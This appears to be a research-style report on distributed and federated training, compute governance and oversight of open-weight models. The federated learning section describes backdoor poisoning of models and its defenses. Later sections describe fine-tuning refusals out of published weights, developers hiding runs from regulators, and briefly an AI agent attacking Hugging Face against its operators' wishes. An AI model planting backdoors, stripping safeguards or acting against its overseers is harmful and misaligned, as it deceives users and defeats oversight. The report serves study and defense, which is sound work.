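Folding@home reached its peak in the spring of 2020 because people wanted to help fight the coronavirus, and the surge was temporary. A language model seems unlikely to attract as much goodwill, so volunteers alone probably wouldn't take a training run far past 10²⁵ FLOP on 2020-era hardware, although home computers have become faster since.

Bitcoin, which pays its participants, suggests that dispersed training could grow much larger. Epoch AI uses one mining company's estimate that adding a quintillion guesses per second to the network costs $30 million. The network was making about 943 quintillion guesses per second, so its equipment would cost nearly $30 billion to build. The same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with about six times as much compute as Grok 4 used.

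Long's estimate is far more optimistic because he compares electricity use, and Bitcoin used about 17 gigawatts. But mining machines cost little for the power they use. The 1.1-gigawatt Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At that price, 17 gigawatts of AI hardware would cost around $540 billion, or 18 times as much as Bitcoin's equipment. Epoch AI's comparison is the better guide because the main expense of an AI data center is chips rather than electricity.

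Even $30 billion may be too high for a network that trains models. A Bitcoin machine can only mine, so its owner will run it for any return above the cost of electricity, but the owner of an AI chip can rent it to someone else. Epoch AI notes that rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. A network would have to match those prices by offering shares in a model that might turn out to be worthless.

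That leaves idle chips, whose owners might accept less. The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, but most of the rest was presumably busy running recommender systems, open-weight models, image generators and the work of smaller developers. Ownership is also more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A network could in theory gather one percent of all AI chips, but a large part of the idle supply belongs to companies that a regulator can easily find.

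From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could expand their hardware 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, their training compute 50- to 5,000-fold. At the current growth rate of 20-fold a year, training compute would reach that ceiling in 1.3 to 2.8 years, in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the current growth could last three to six years, but that would fit a rate of about fourfold a year, which is slower than the frontier's.

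The correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that training runs over the internet will not catch up with the frontier this decade. Even at the top of the range, a network would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in autumn 2028. If the fivefold trend holds, frontier runs would be about 30 times larger by then.

### Volunteers are easy to notice

Organizers of a training network that depends on strangers have to tell them where to sign up, what hardware they need and what they will earn. Epoch AI could compile its growth figures largely because Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis announce their runs and put their networks online. A regulator could track these runs the same way. Such a project would become harder to keep secret with each added participant, since any of them could reveal it.

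Identifying the participants is harder. Folding@home is publicly known, but an authority that wanted to act against individual contributors would need a list of its two million machines, and many of the contributors would live in other countries. Models are easy to assess after training if the project publishes their weights. Regulators would therefore still know that volunteers were training a powerful model and could find out what it could do, but they would have trouble finding anyone able to comply with an order.

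### One company with many sites

A large company does not advertise for contributors, but it has an address, and its data centers are too big to hide. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and permits, and finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Analysts can do this even when the owner has little reason to help. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included an estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. A government with spies and customs records should be able to measure such sites at least as well as a research institute can.

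Spreading a run over several sites would do little to change this. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt study examined whether distance would stop a company from training that way. Its 23 hypothetical sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. One such plant, Rock Springs in Maryland, runs only when demand peaks, so it generates 2 percent of the electricity it could in a year.

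The study assumes conventional training, in which the sites average their gradients after every batch. The chips would need about five seconds to process a batch, so the sites would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent. Distance is no obstacle, since the signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel all 4,800 km of fiber. Capacity is more demanding, because neighboring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the entire network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, excluding chips.

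Companies still prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it. Long-distance links between sites can fail and complicate the software, and building in several states requires several sets of permits. A campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need constant communication, which a scattered cluster might not be able to support. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to split runs mainly when they need more than about 10 gigawatts.

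A regulator would have more sites to inspect, but little of such a project would be hidden. The smallest site in the study would draw 300 megawatts, and crews would have to lay dedicated fiber along highways between all the sites. Transformer reported that Microsoft had already signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion, a conspicuous sign of what a company is planning. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity for frontier training, however many buildings they spread it over. A government could track those companies' chip purchases instead of counting their buildings.

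Reinforcement learning may weaken part of this argument, because the machines that generate practice attempts do not need special fiber and can work in smaller facilities. If developers used most of their compute this way, regulators would lose some of the physical signs of a training run. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warned that nobody understood this new kind of training well enough to be sure. But developers would still have to buy or rent the chips, so the loss would mostly affect regulators that relied on satellite images and construction permits.

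### A developer that does not want to be found

The hardest case is a well-funded developer that wants to avoid registration. It doesn't need to recruit strangers, and it would try not to leave the kind of trail a large company leaves. If it split a training run among several cloud providers, a regulator could miss the run unless someone combined the providers' reports, even if each report was honest and complete.

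Providers already keep useful records of how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them, because they need these for billing and spotting fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that each provider's records cover only its own business, and that they exclude machines a developer owns. Software can recognize AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy when the customer cooperates. It is less accurate when a run is spread across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Kryś and colleagues think detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Heim and Pilz are less worried, but their confidence also depends on a government program for such sharing.

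Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring, and argues that regulators must design rules to detect and prevent such training.

Whether a developer would bother to hide a training run depends on what the rules demand. A company that sells its models in Europe gains little from hiding one, because it must reveal the model at launch anyway and for now would mainly have to file reports and run tests. A developer that a rule would stop from training has much more reason to hide, such as a company under export controls or a country that has secretly decided to break a worldwide cap. Hidden runs are therefore a modest problem for today's thresholds but a severe one for more ambitious proposals, such as a worldwide cap.

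Larger training runs are also harder to keep secret, because somebody has to pay for all the chips and a large technical staff has to keep quiet. Heim and Pilz consider it unlikely that anyone could secretly build the data centers for a frontier run. Secrecy is easier below the frontier, where the number of chips is no longer extraordinary. Regulators are therefore most likely to miss runs that are large enough to fall under a law but too small to stand out among ordinary commercial computing.

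### Legal thresholds come before the frontier

Training runs over the internet would reach the fixed legal thresholds much sooner than the five or six years forecast for catching up with the largest companies. If networks grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2027 and California's 10²⁶ around the end of 2027. Those dates look too early, since no larger run has finished since March. If the networks grew only as fast as the frontier has, they would pass the European threshold in early 2028 and California's in mid-2029.

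A model of that size would be well behind the best models of its day. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark presents Covenant-72B as a challenge to the political economy of AI, but he compares it with a model from 2023. The lag offers some protection, since governments would already have seen what larger models could do. The later model could still be harmful, though, because 10²⁵ FLOP should produce a more capable model in 2028 than it did in 2023. If developers discover by 2027 that their models can do serious harm, a network might be able to train a comparable model a few years later.

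The Commission will probably know in advance when a public network is going to cross the EU's compute threshold, perhaps to the day. Restricting the network will be harder, because the legal duties fall on a provider and the network may not have one that can carry them out. With a developer in hiding, the difficulty is detection. This problem already exists, because a developer can split a run among compute providers without waiting for volunteer networks to grow. Neither problem yet extends to the largest runs, which still require more chips than anyone could easily borrow or conceal.

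Epoch AI concludes that rules relying on training taking place in large data centers can only control models too large to train elsewhere. In March 2026 that lower limit was at least 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and it will rise with each larger training run over the internet. Counters built into chips could in principle cover training below that limit, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to install them in enough machines. Even if chipmakers had begun in 2026, such counters would not be widespread before late 2031.

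## What federated learning hides from its coordinator

Federated learning is designed so that the coordinator receives participants' model updates but never their data. With added cryptography, the coordinator cannot see the individual updates either. A regulator can therefore know that a training run exists, who organizes it and how much computing it uses, and still not know what data the model is learning from.

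### Training where the data is

Google researchers developed the method for phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to improve keyboards and photo apps with what people type and photograph, without uploading their messages and pictures. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats the following round:

1. The coordinator picks some participants at random and sends them the current weights.
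2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, often making several passes.
3. Each participant sends back its new weights.
4. The coordinator averages them, counting participants with more data more heavily, and uses the result to start the next round.

The average in step 4 is

w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

where wₖ stands for participant k's weights, nₖ for the number of its training examples and n for the total. Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one of the weights. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. A plain average would be about 0.37, so the weighting pulls the result toward the largest hospital's value.

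DiLoCo follows much the same scheme. The main difference is that the organizers supplied the data in a run like Covenant-72B, whereas a federated participant brings data that nobody else may see.

The participants must start each round from the same weights, which the coordinator distributes. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two models that had started from different random weights, the combined model performed badly. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater et al., 2026) points out that whoever runs the server also chooses the training objective, the model design and the rule for combining updates. It concludes that federated learning may decentralize data storage but does not decentralize decision-making. Participants could negotiate a shared veto over these choices, but the algorithm doesn't give them one.

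### Masks that cancel out

A model update can reveal information about the data it was computed from, even if the data itself is never sent. Some language models have a weight for each word in their vocabulary that changes only if the word occurs in the training text. With such a model, anyone who sees a phone's update can tell which words its owner has typed.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues noticed in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) that the coordinator needs only the sum of the updates. In their method, secure aggregation, each pair of participants agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

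Suppose participants A, B and C have the updates 1, 2 and 9. A and B agree on the mask 4, A and C on 7, and B and C on 3:

| Participant | Update | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +4 +7 | 12 |
| B | 2 | −4 +3 | 1 |
| C | 9 | −7 −3 | −1 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator learns only that the updates add up to 12. A's message is also 12, but that is a coincidence. Real systems draw the masks at random from a large range and let the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so each message looks like a random number. Weighted averaging still works, because participants can multiply their updates by their number of examples before masking.

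Phones often lose their connection, and then the masks no longer cancel. If B drops out, the coordinator gets 12 − 1 = 11, although A's and C's updates add up to 10. So the participants give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, which the others can use to reconstruct a missing participant's masks. A dishonest coordinator could pretend that B had dropped out and use the pieces to unmask B's update. To prevent that, each participant adds a second mask, and the others help remove either that participant's pairwise masks or its second mask, but never both.

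This protection requires a fairly modest amount of extra bandwidth. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that, compared with training without it, each participant would send 1.73 times as much data in a group of about 1,000, and 1.98 times as much in a group of about 16,000 with larger updates.

Secure aggregation does not protect the sum itself. If B and C tell the coordinator their updates, it can subtract them and find A's. The finished model may also have memorized some of the data. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise, so that the result would look almost the same without any one participant. The formal requirement is

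Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, D and D′ are the data with and without one participant, S is any set of possible results, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, a participant's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent, apart from δ. But noise also makes the model worse. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), a review of federated projects at US national laboratories and elsewhere, warns that researchers have shown better trade-offs between privacy and quality only in controlled settings, not on the largest deployed systems.

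### What remains for an overseer

The coordinator still knows that the run exists, and it can end the run or test the shared model after every round. If a test showed that the model had suddenly become much better at hacking, a coordinator that could see the individual updates could look for the one responsible and leave it out. With secure aggregation, it would know only that the change came from someone in that round.

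The coordinator also cannot search the training data for dangerous material, as outsiders could if a developer published its data in the way Long proposes. It could ask participants to filter their own data, but it could not verify that they had done so without special hardware that proved which software they had run. A regulator could not get the data from the coordinator and would have to approach each participant, perhaps in several countries.

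Restricting access to the model is also hard because the coordinator sends copies to participants in every round, and any of them could leak it. Kotevska and colleagues describe a watermarking method that marks each participant's copy differently so that investigators can trace a leak. It worked almost perfectly in a test with ten participants and a small image dataset, but nobody has validated such tracing on the largest models.

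### Corrupted updates

Secrecy also protects participants who want to sabotage the model. In a backdoor attack, a participant trains its copy to misbehave when a particular trigger appears in a request and to act normally otherwise. The shared model can pick up this behavior when the coordinator averages the updates, and ordinary tests will probably miss it because they don't contain the trigger.

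*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such attacks on language models with about 7 billion parameters, with up to four malicious participants out of ten. Two existing defenses that flag unusual updates usually helped little, partly because honest participants with different data also send very different updates. FedGraph flags participants whose updates agree suspiciously well. It identified attackers with 95.5 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 2.33 percent of honest participants.

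The attacks then succeeded less than 10 percent of the time in most tests. When the attackers tried to make the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, the rate stayed between 29 and 50 percent. But it was about as high without the trigger, so most of these errors were probably the model's ordinary mistakes. A bigger limitation is that FedGraph has to compare every update with every other, which the coordinator cannot do if secure aggregation hides the updates.

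Participants don't have to be malicious to plant a backdoor. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied groups in which everyone followed the rules but some had unknowingly collected tainted examples from public sources, and the backdoor still took hold. Two of three defenses kept its success rate close to zero as long as most participants had clean data, but they lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percent. All three failed once most participants had tainted data.

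FreqFed, one of the two defenses that worked for Zhao and colleagues, was among those that did poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly had similar data, which makes a corrupted update easier to spot. Hospitals and companies that join a federation because their data differ are closer to the harder case that Chen and colleagues tested.

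### Checking updates that nobody can see

Touat and colleagues describe a conflict between defenses against corrupted updates, which require inspecting and comparing individual contributions, and privacy methods, which hide those contributions. Covenant-72B's validator could test each contribution because the run used no private data. If participants add differential privacy noise themselves, corrupted updates become harder to spot because honest updates vary more.

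The simplest defenses limit how far one participant can move the average. If three participants send updates of 1, 2 and 9, the plain average is 4. If the coordinator clips every update to a maximum of 3, the 9 becomes a 3 and the average falls to 2. The coordinator could instead use the median, which is 2 whether the third participant sends 9 or 9,000. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging and also gives 2. *ByzSFL* (2025) reports that trimmed means can tolerate up to half of participants being malicious.

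These defenses cannot distinguish a malicious update from an honest one based on unusual data. If C is a hospital with unusual patients, its 9 may be the round's most valuable contribution, but all three methods discard most of it.

Clipping can work even when the coordinator cannot see the updates. A zero-knowledge proof lets a participant prove, for example, that a number is at most 3 without revealing it. Such proofs used to be slow. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) combines them with secure aggregation in three exchanges between the coordinator and the participants. The best earlier system needed 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 participants, but *Armadillo* requires each participant to do about 1.6 times as much computation. The experiments assume that at most 5 percent of participants are corrupt.

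Armadillo still lets a dishonest participant submit any number within the permitted range. C could send 3 when its honest update was 2, and could do so in every round. Limiting an update's size also doesn't show the coordinator what the update teaches the model, so a participant could teach it about pathogens through small updates and pass every check.

Giskard, Touat and colleagues' system, computes a median without a coordinator. Small committees of participants jointly count the answers to yes-or-no questions without anyone seeing an individual answer. In the example, they would first find that two of the three updates are at most 8, so the median is no higher than 8. Two are also at most 4 and at most 2, but only one is at most 1, so the median must be 2. The real system does this for every weight and adds noise to the counts for differential privacy.

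Touat and colleagues tested Giskard with up to a million participants, and it tolerates just under a quarter of them being corrupted. Its busiest participant sends nearly a thousand times less data than the busiest participant in the closest competing system. Privacy and protection against sabotage are therefore compatible to some extent, but Giskard has no coordinator that a regulator could question or order to stop.

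Any defense that relies on an honest majority also fails if one person can register many times. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests signatures that would expose repeated submissions without identifying the sender. Somebody still has to decide who gets a signature, which is easy for a group of hospitals and hard for a network open to strangers.

### The largest federated runs

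Measured by the size of the model, the largest reported federated training of a language model took place at three US nuclear weapons laboratories: Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Kotevska and colleagues report that the laboratories continued the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on recent scientific papers. Each laboratory held a third of the papers. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, gives the size of the dataset as 2 billion tokens, which the models read twice. His slides from August still listed the federated run of the largest model as work in progress. At full length, it would take

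6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than a thirtieth of INTELLECT-1's total and about a six-thousandth of the European threshold. Most of the model's ability came from Meta's original, centralized training.

The largest federated model trained from scratch seems to be smaller. In *Photon*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 H100 chips in Utah, Texas, Quebec and the Indian state of Maharashtra, with the coordinator in England. The model predicted text better than a centrally trained one and took 96 hours instead of 148, but 97 of those 148 hours came from assuming that the centralized run also had to use a slow connection. In an ordinary data center, the centralized run would probably have finished sooner than the federated one. The experiment tested the method over long distances, but only on public text.

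A larger attempt may follow in Europe, where EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of a 27B EURO STACK LLM Using SYNNQ Pulse* describes a plan for a model with 27 billion parameters. Flower Labs (2026), a leading federated learning company, built its strongest model, Endeavor 1.0, on existing open-weight models, and its announcement does not mention federated training. Endeavor scores 92.0 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Federated learning is therefore not yet a way to reach the frontier.

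Federated learning can still matter for dangerous capabilities because of the data it makes available for training. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* says the three laboratories' project serves nuclear deterrence and aims to shorten modernization work that takes over a decade. According to Kotevska and colleagues, the laboratories have since moved the system to classified machines and trained models on their proprietary data. A model with specialized weapons knowledge could be dangerous even if its training compute were a tiny fraction of any threshold.

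Oversight is probably better in this case than for most AI projects, since all three laboratories belong to one government agency and have signed an agreement on transferring weights. The remaining danger is that the shared weights could leak training data. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* lists preventing the model from memorizing the data as a subject for further research, and Kotevska and colleagues say that methods for measuring leakage from shared weights have not yet been validated on the largest systems.

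A group without such supervision could use the same method. Several biology laboratories, for example, could train a model on unpublished pathogen data without showing it to one another. A regulator that relied on compute thresholds or searches of public datasets would not notice the training.

### What participants gain

The best argument for federated learning is that it lets models train on useful data that the owners cannot or will not hand over. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) simulated up to ten hospitals by dividing clinical texts among them. With up to five sites, the shared model found medical terms and relationships almost as well as a model trained on all the texts together, and with ten it did moderately worse. Models trained at a single site got much worse as each site's share of the texts shrank. Sherpa.ai (2026), in *Towards the Next Frontier of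 LLMs, Training on Private Data*, also found that federated fine-tuning gave results close to those of centralized training, though the company sells a platform for federated learning.

Federated learning also makes cooperation across borders easier. Kryś and colleagues note that countries could train a model together while their data stayed under their own laws. Kotevska and colleagues, who treat contracts and legal approval as seriously as the technology, found that federations most often fail for lack of coordination among people and organizations.

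Rival AI companies could in principle use federated learning to detect misuse. Each has private logs of people trying to misuse its models, and a detector trained on all the logs might recognize methods that any one company has rarely seen. There is no public example of developers doing this. Mozilla.ai's *Federate Phishing Detection* describes the closest example, a detector that learns to recognize fraudulent web addresses without collecting anyone's browsing data.

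Companies could share model testing in a similar way. Organizations run Flower Labs' benchmark tasks inside their own systems and send back only sanitized results. A government laboratory could likewise test a model on classified questions without showing them to the developer, if it could run the model on its own machines.

A joint misuse detector would have the same weaknesses as any federated model. Attackers can write to all the companies' chatbots, so they could plant misleading examples in the logs of several honest participants, much as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The detector would also not reveal that the same person had asked one company for the first half of a dangerous procedure and another for the second. To find this out, the companies would have to compare individual users' records, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

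## What publishing model weights does to oversight

Volunteer networks are probably years away from training a leading model, but anyone can already download a model that is only months behind the best. Companies such as DeepSeek and Z.AI, both Chinese, train these models centrally and then publish the weights. Before a company publishes the weights, it alone decides who may use the model, which requests the model refuses and when to withdraw it. Afterwards, everyone with a copy makes those decisions for that copy. Overseers can detect the developer as easily as before and assess the model much better, but they lose most of their power to restrict or stop it.

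### Known developers and unknown users

Publishing a model's weights does not hide its training run. It also makes the model's existence public, whereas a company can use a closed model internally without telling anyone.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that after a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. Z.AI, which faces this problem itself, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization. A provider of a closed model can put a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into everything the model produces, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave it out, which makes deepfakes and automated phishing harder to trace.

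This is a real loss, but closed providers' oversight is also incomplete. Tse and colleagues note that these providers have only a narrow view of what customers do with a model, and OpenAI failed to notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

### What outsiders learn from the weights

Anyone can study a published model without permission, while the evaluators who work inside OpenAI and Anthropic need the companies' permission for nearly everything they see. AISI has tested Chinese open-weight models on its cyber ranges, and OpenAI tested three of them before releasing its own open-weight model. Researchers who have the weights can also retrain a model or examine its internal activity, which they cannot do through a chat window. After DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, independent groups could study the inner workings of a model close to the frontier for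 the first time in months.

Some of the outsiders' findings were unwelcome to developers. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, had left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers then trained the published model on the missing genomes and improved some of the abilities the developers had wanted to prevent. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if it had been trained on those genomes from the start, so the precaution may still have helped. But the experiment, which required access to the weights, showed that the precaution's effect was at least partly reversible.

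Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safety training. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork could therefore remove some of the safeguards by accident. The finding also matters to closed developers that let customers fine-tune their models.

In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and others argue that open weights can make AI safer, as public code has done for software, because many people can look for flaws. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* disputes the comparison because openness also lets users easily remove a model's safeguards. Fixes to open-weight models also spread slowly because users must choose to install them, whereas a provider can fix a closed model for all its customers at once. Tse and colleagues warn that one unfixed flaw in a popular base model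 can therefore cause failures in many products.

Timing limits the gain for oversight even more, because outside researchers usually get the weights on the same day as everyone else. If they discover a dangerous skill a week later, they can warn defenders and influence the next release, but they can't keep the model out of circulation. The decision to publish depends on tests that the developer runs or arranges beforehand.

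### Playing the attacker before release

Developers have often tested open-weight models by counting how many harmful requests they refuse. This measures little of what a model can do after someone has altered it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore altered OpenAI's gpt-oss before the company released it in August 2025. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could further train a finished model but not train one like it from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make gpt-oss stop refusing requests and become as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

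Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues judged the biology results by comparing the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. It was still far worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It did about as well as o3 on further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. The version trained for hacking also fell short of o3.

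OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish. The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not train those models for harm and so underestimated how dangerous they could become. It was less cautious in that the company that wanted to release the model also designed the test, and the test used 2025 methods. If attackers find better methods, OpenAI can retest both its closed models and gpt-oss, but it can withdraw only the closed ones, because copies of gpt-oss will stay in circulation.

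Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. Monitoring and restricted access reduce the risk from a closed model, so a capability that is acceptable in a closed model may be a reason not to publish a model's weights.

### Safeguards that have to survive in the weights

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can rely only on safeguards built into the weights, and anyone can try to train those away. Refusal training is the most common such safeguard, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as often easy to reverse. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

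A more promising approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained without text on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. The models scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer. Their scores stayed low through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training intended to teach them this knowledge.

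For a model with 7 billion weights, training on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is about nine hours of work for one H100 chip. At the price that Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, a million dollars would buy more than 100,000 times as much. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a hobbyist but says little about the well-funded attacker whom Wallace and colleagues imagined. Such an attacker would also need suitable text to train on, though, and a large collection of dangerous biology may be harder to get than the chips.

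Other attempts at filtering have done worse:

| Model | What the developers held back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models | Text on dual-use biology | Resisted 300 million tokens of retraining |
| Evo 2 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Retraining improved some of the unwanted abilities |
| gpt-oss | About half of several biology datasets | No clear loss of biology skill |

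OpenAI filtered some hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data, but this only halved the amount of data from the biology datasets in the table. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as they would have expected without the filtering. The remaining half probably still gave the model plenty to learn from.

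Even thorough filtering removes only information the model would have learned in training. A user can still give the model a dangerous document or let it search the web, and OpenAI has found that web search substantially improves scores on its biology risk tests. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Part of the danger in biology comes from specialized facts that most users never need. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a developer could hardly remove that knowledge and still sell a coding assistant.

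Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training, so that developers can remove that part before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that this would give a developer two models from one run, a complete one for trusted users and a safer one for the public. That would be valuable for oversight, but someone first has to show that outsiders can't restore the knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a November 2025 update to the assessment that Bengio leads, called technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature". It also noted that people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable their safeguards or to do harmful tasks.

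### Recalling a model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to shut off everyone's access, which Anthropic used in June 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

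In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. No government could have shut that model down by sending a letter. Z.AI could have removed the files from its own pages, but people who already had copies could have kept running, altering and sharing them.

The June directive is evidence for both sides of the dispute. Critics of decentralization can point out that a government stopped two very capable models within days and got stronger safeguards in return. Advocates can answer that one official's letter cut off customers worldwide who had done nothing wrong. An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust abroad that outlasted the directive and mentions that even Palantir, an American defense contractor, told customers to seek independence through open-weight models. Users who fear a sudden cutoff value open weights because nobody can take them back, which is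 also why open weights worry regulators.

Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes, among the risks that open weights make worse, because they see no substantial evidence for it. That seems too generous, because publishing weights would make a model that behaves this way much harder to stop, even if it doesn't make such behavior more likely. OpenAI could deactivate the prototype that attacked Hugging Face because it had the only copies.

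### Four to seven months to prepare

Open-weight models reach new levels of skill later than closed ones, which gives defenders some time. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The estimate is based on two kinds of test. In one, AISI gave models 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The other was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on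 average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released.

AISI considers its range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. But a real attacker has to connect many steps, so the ranges may be the better guide to what a model could do unaided. AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

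Open-weight models were also cheaper. A run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 runs with the weakest of these models for the price of one with the strongest. The extra runs help if each has some independent chance of success, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

In those months, defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have free access to a similar tool. This requires closed developers to give defenders early access and organizations to install the fixes. Many organizations take longer to install a fix than a software company takes to write it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defenses.

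The same lag would probably be much less useful in biology. A few months may be enough to repair a software flaw, but developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually takes far longer. AISI measured the lag only for hacking, and it could be quite different in biology.

The gap can also change quickly. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would match those two between August and November. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether they would.

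### The marginal risk of GLM-5.2

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a developer should publish a particular model, which a lag of a few months doesn't settle. An analyst names a specific threat, then describes how serious it already is without open models and what defenses exist. The analyst then presents evidence of what the open model adds, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

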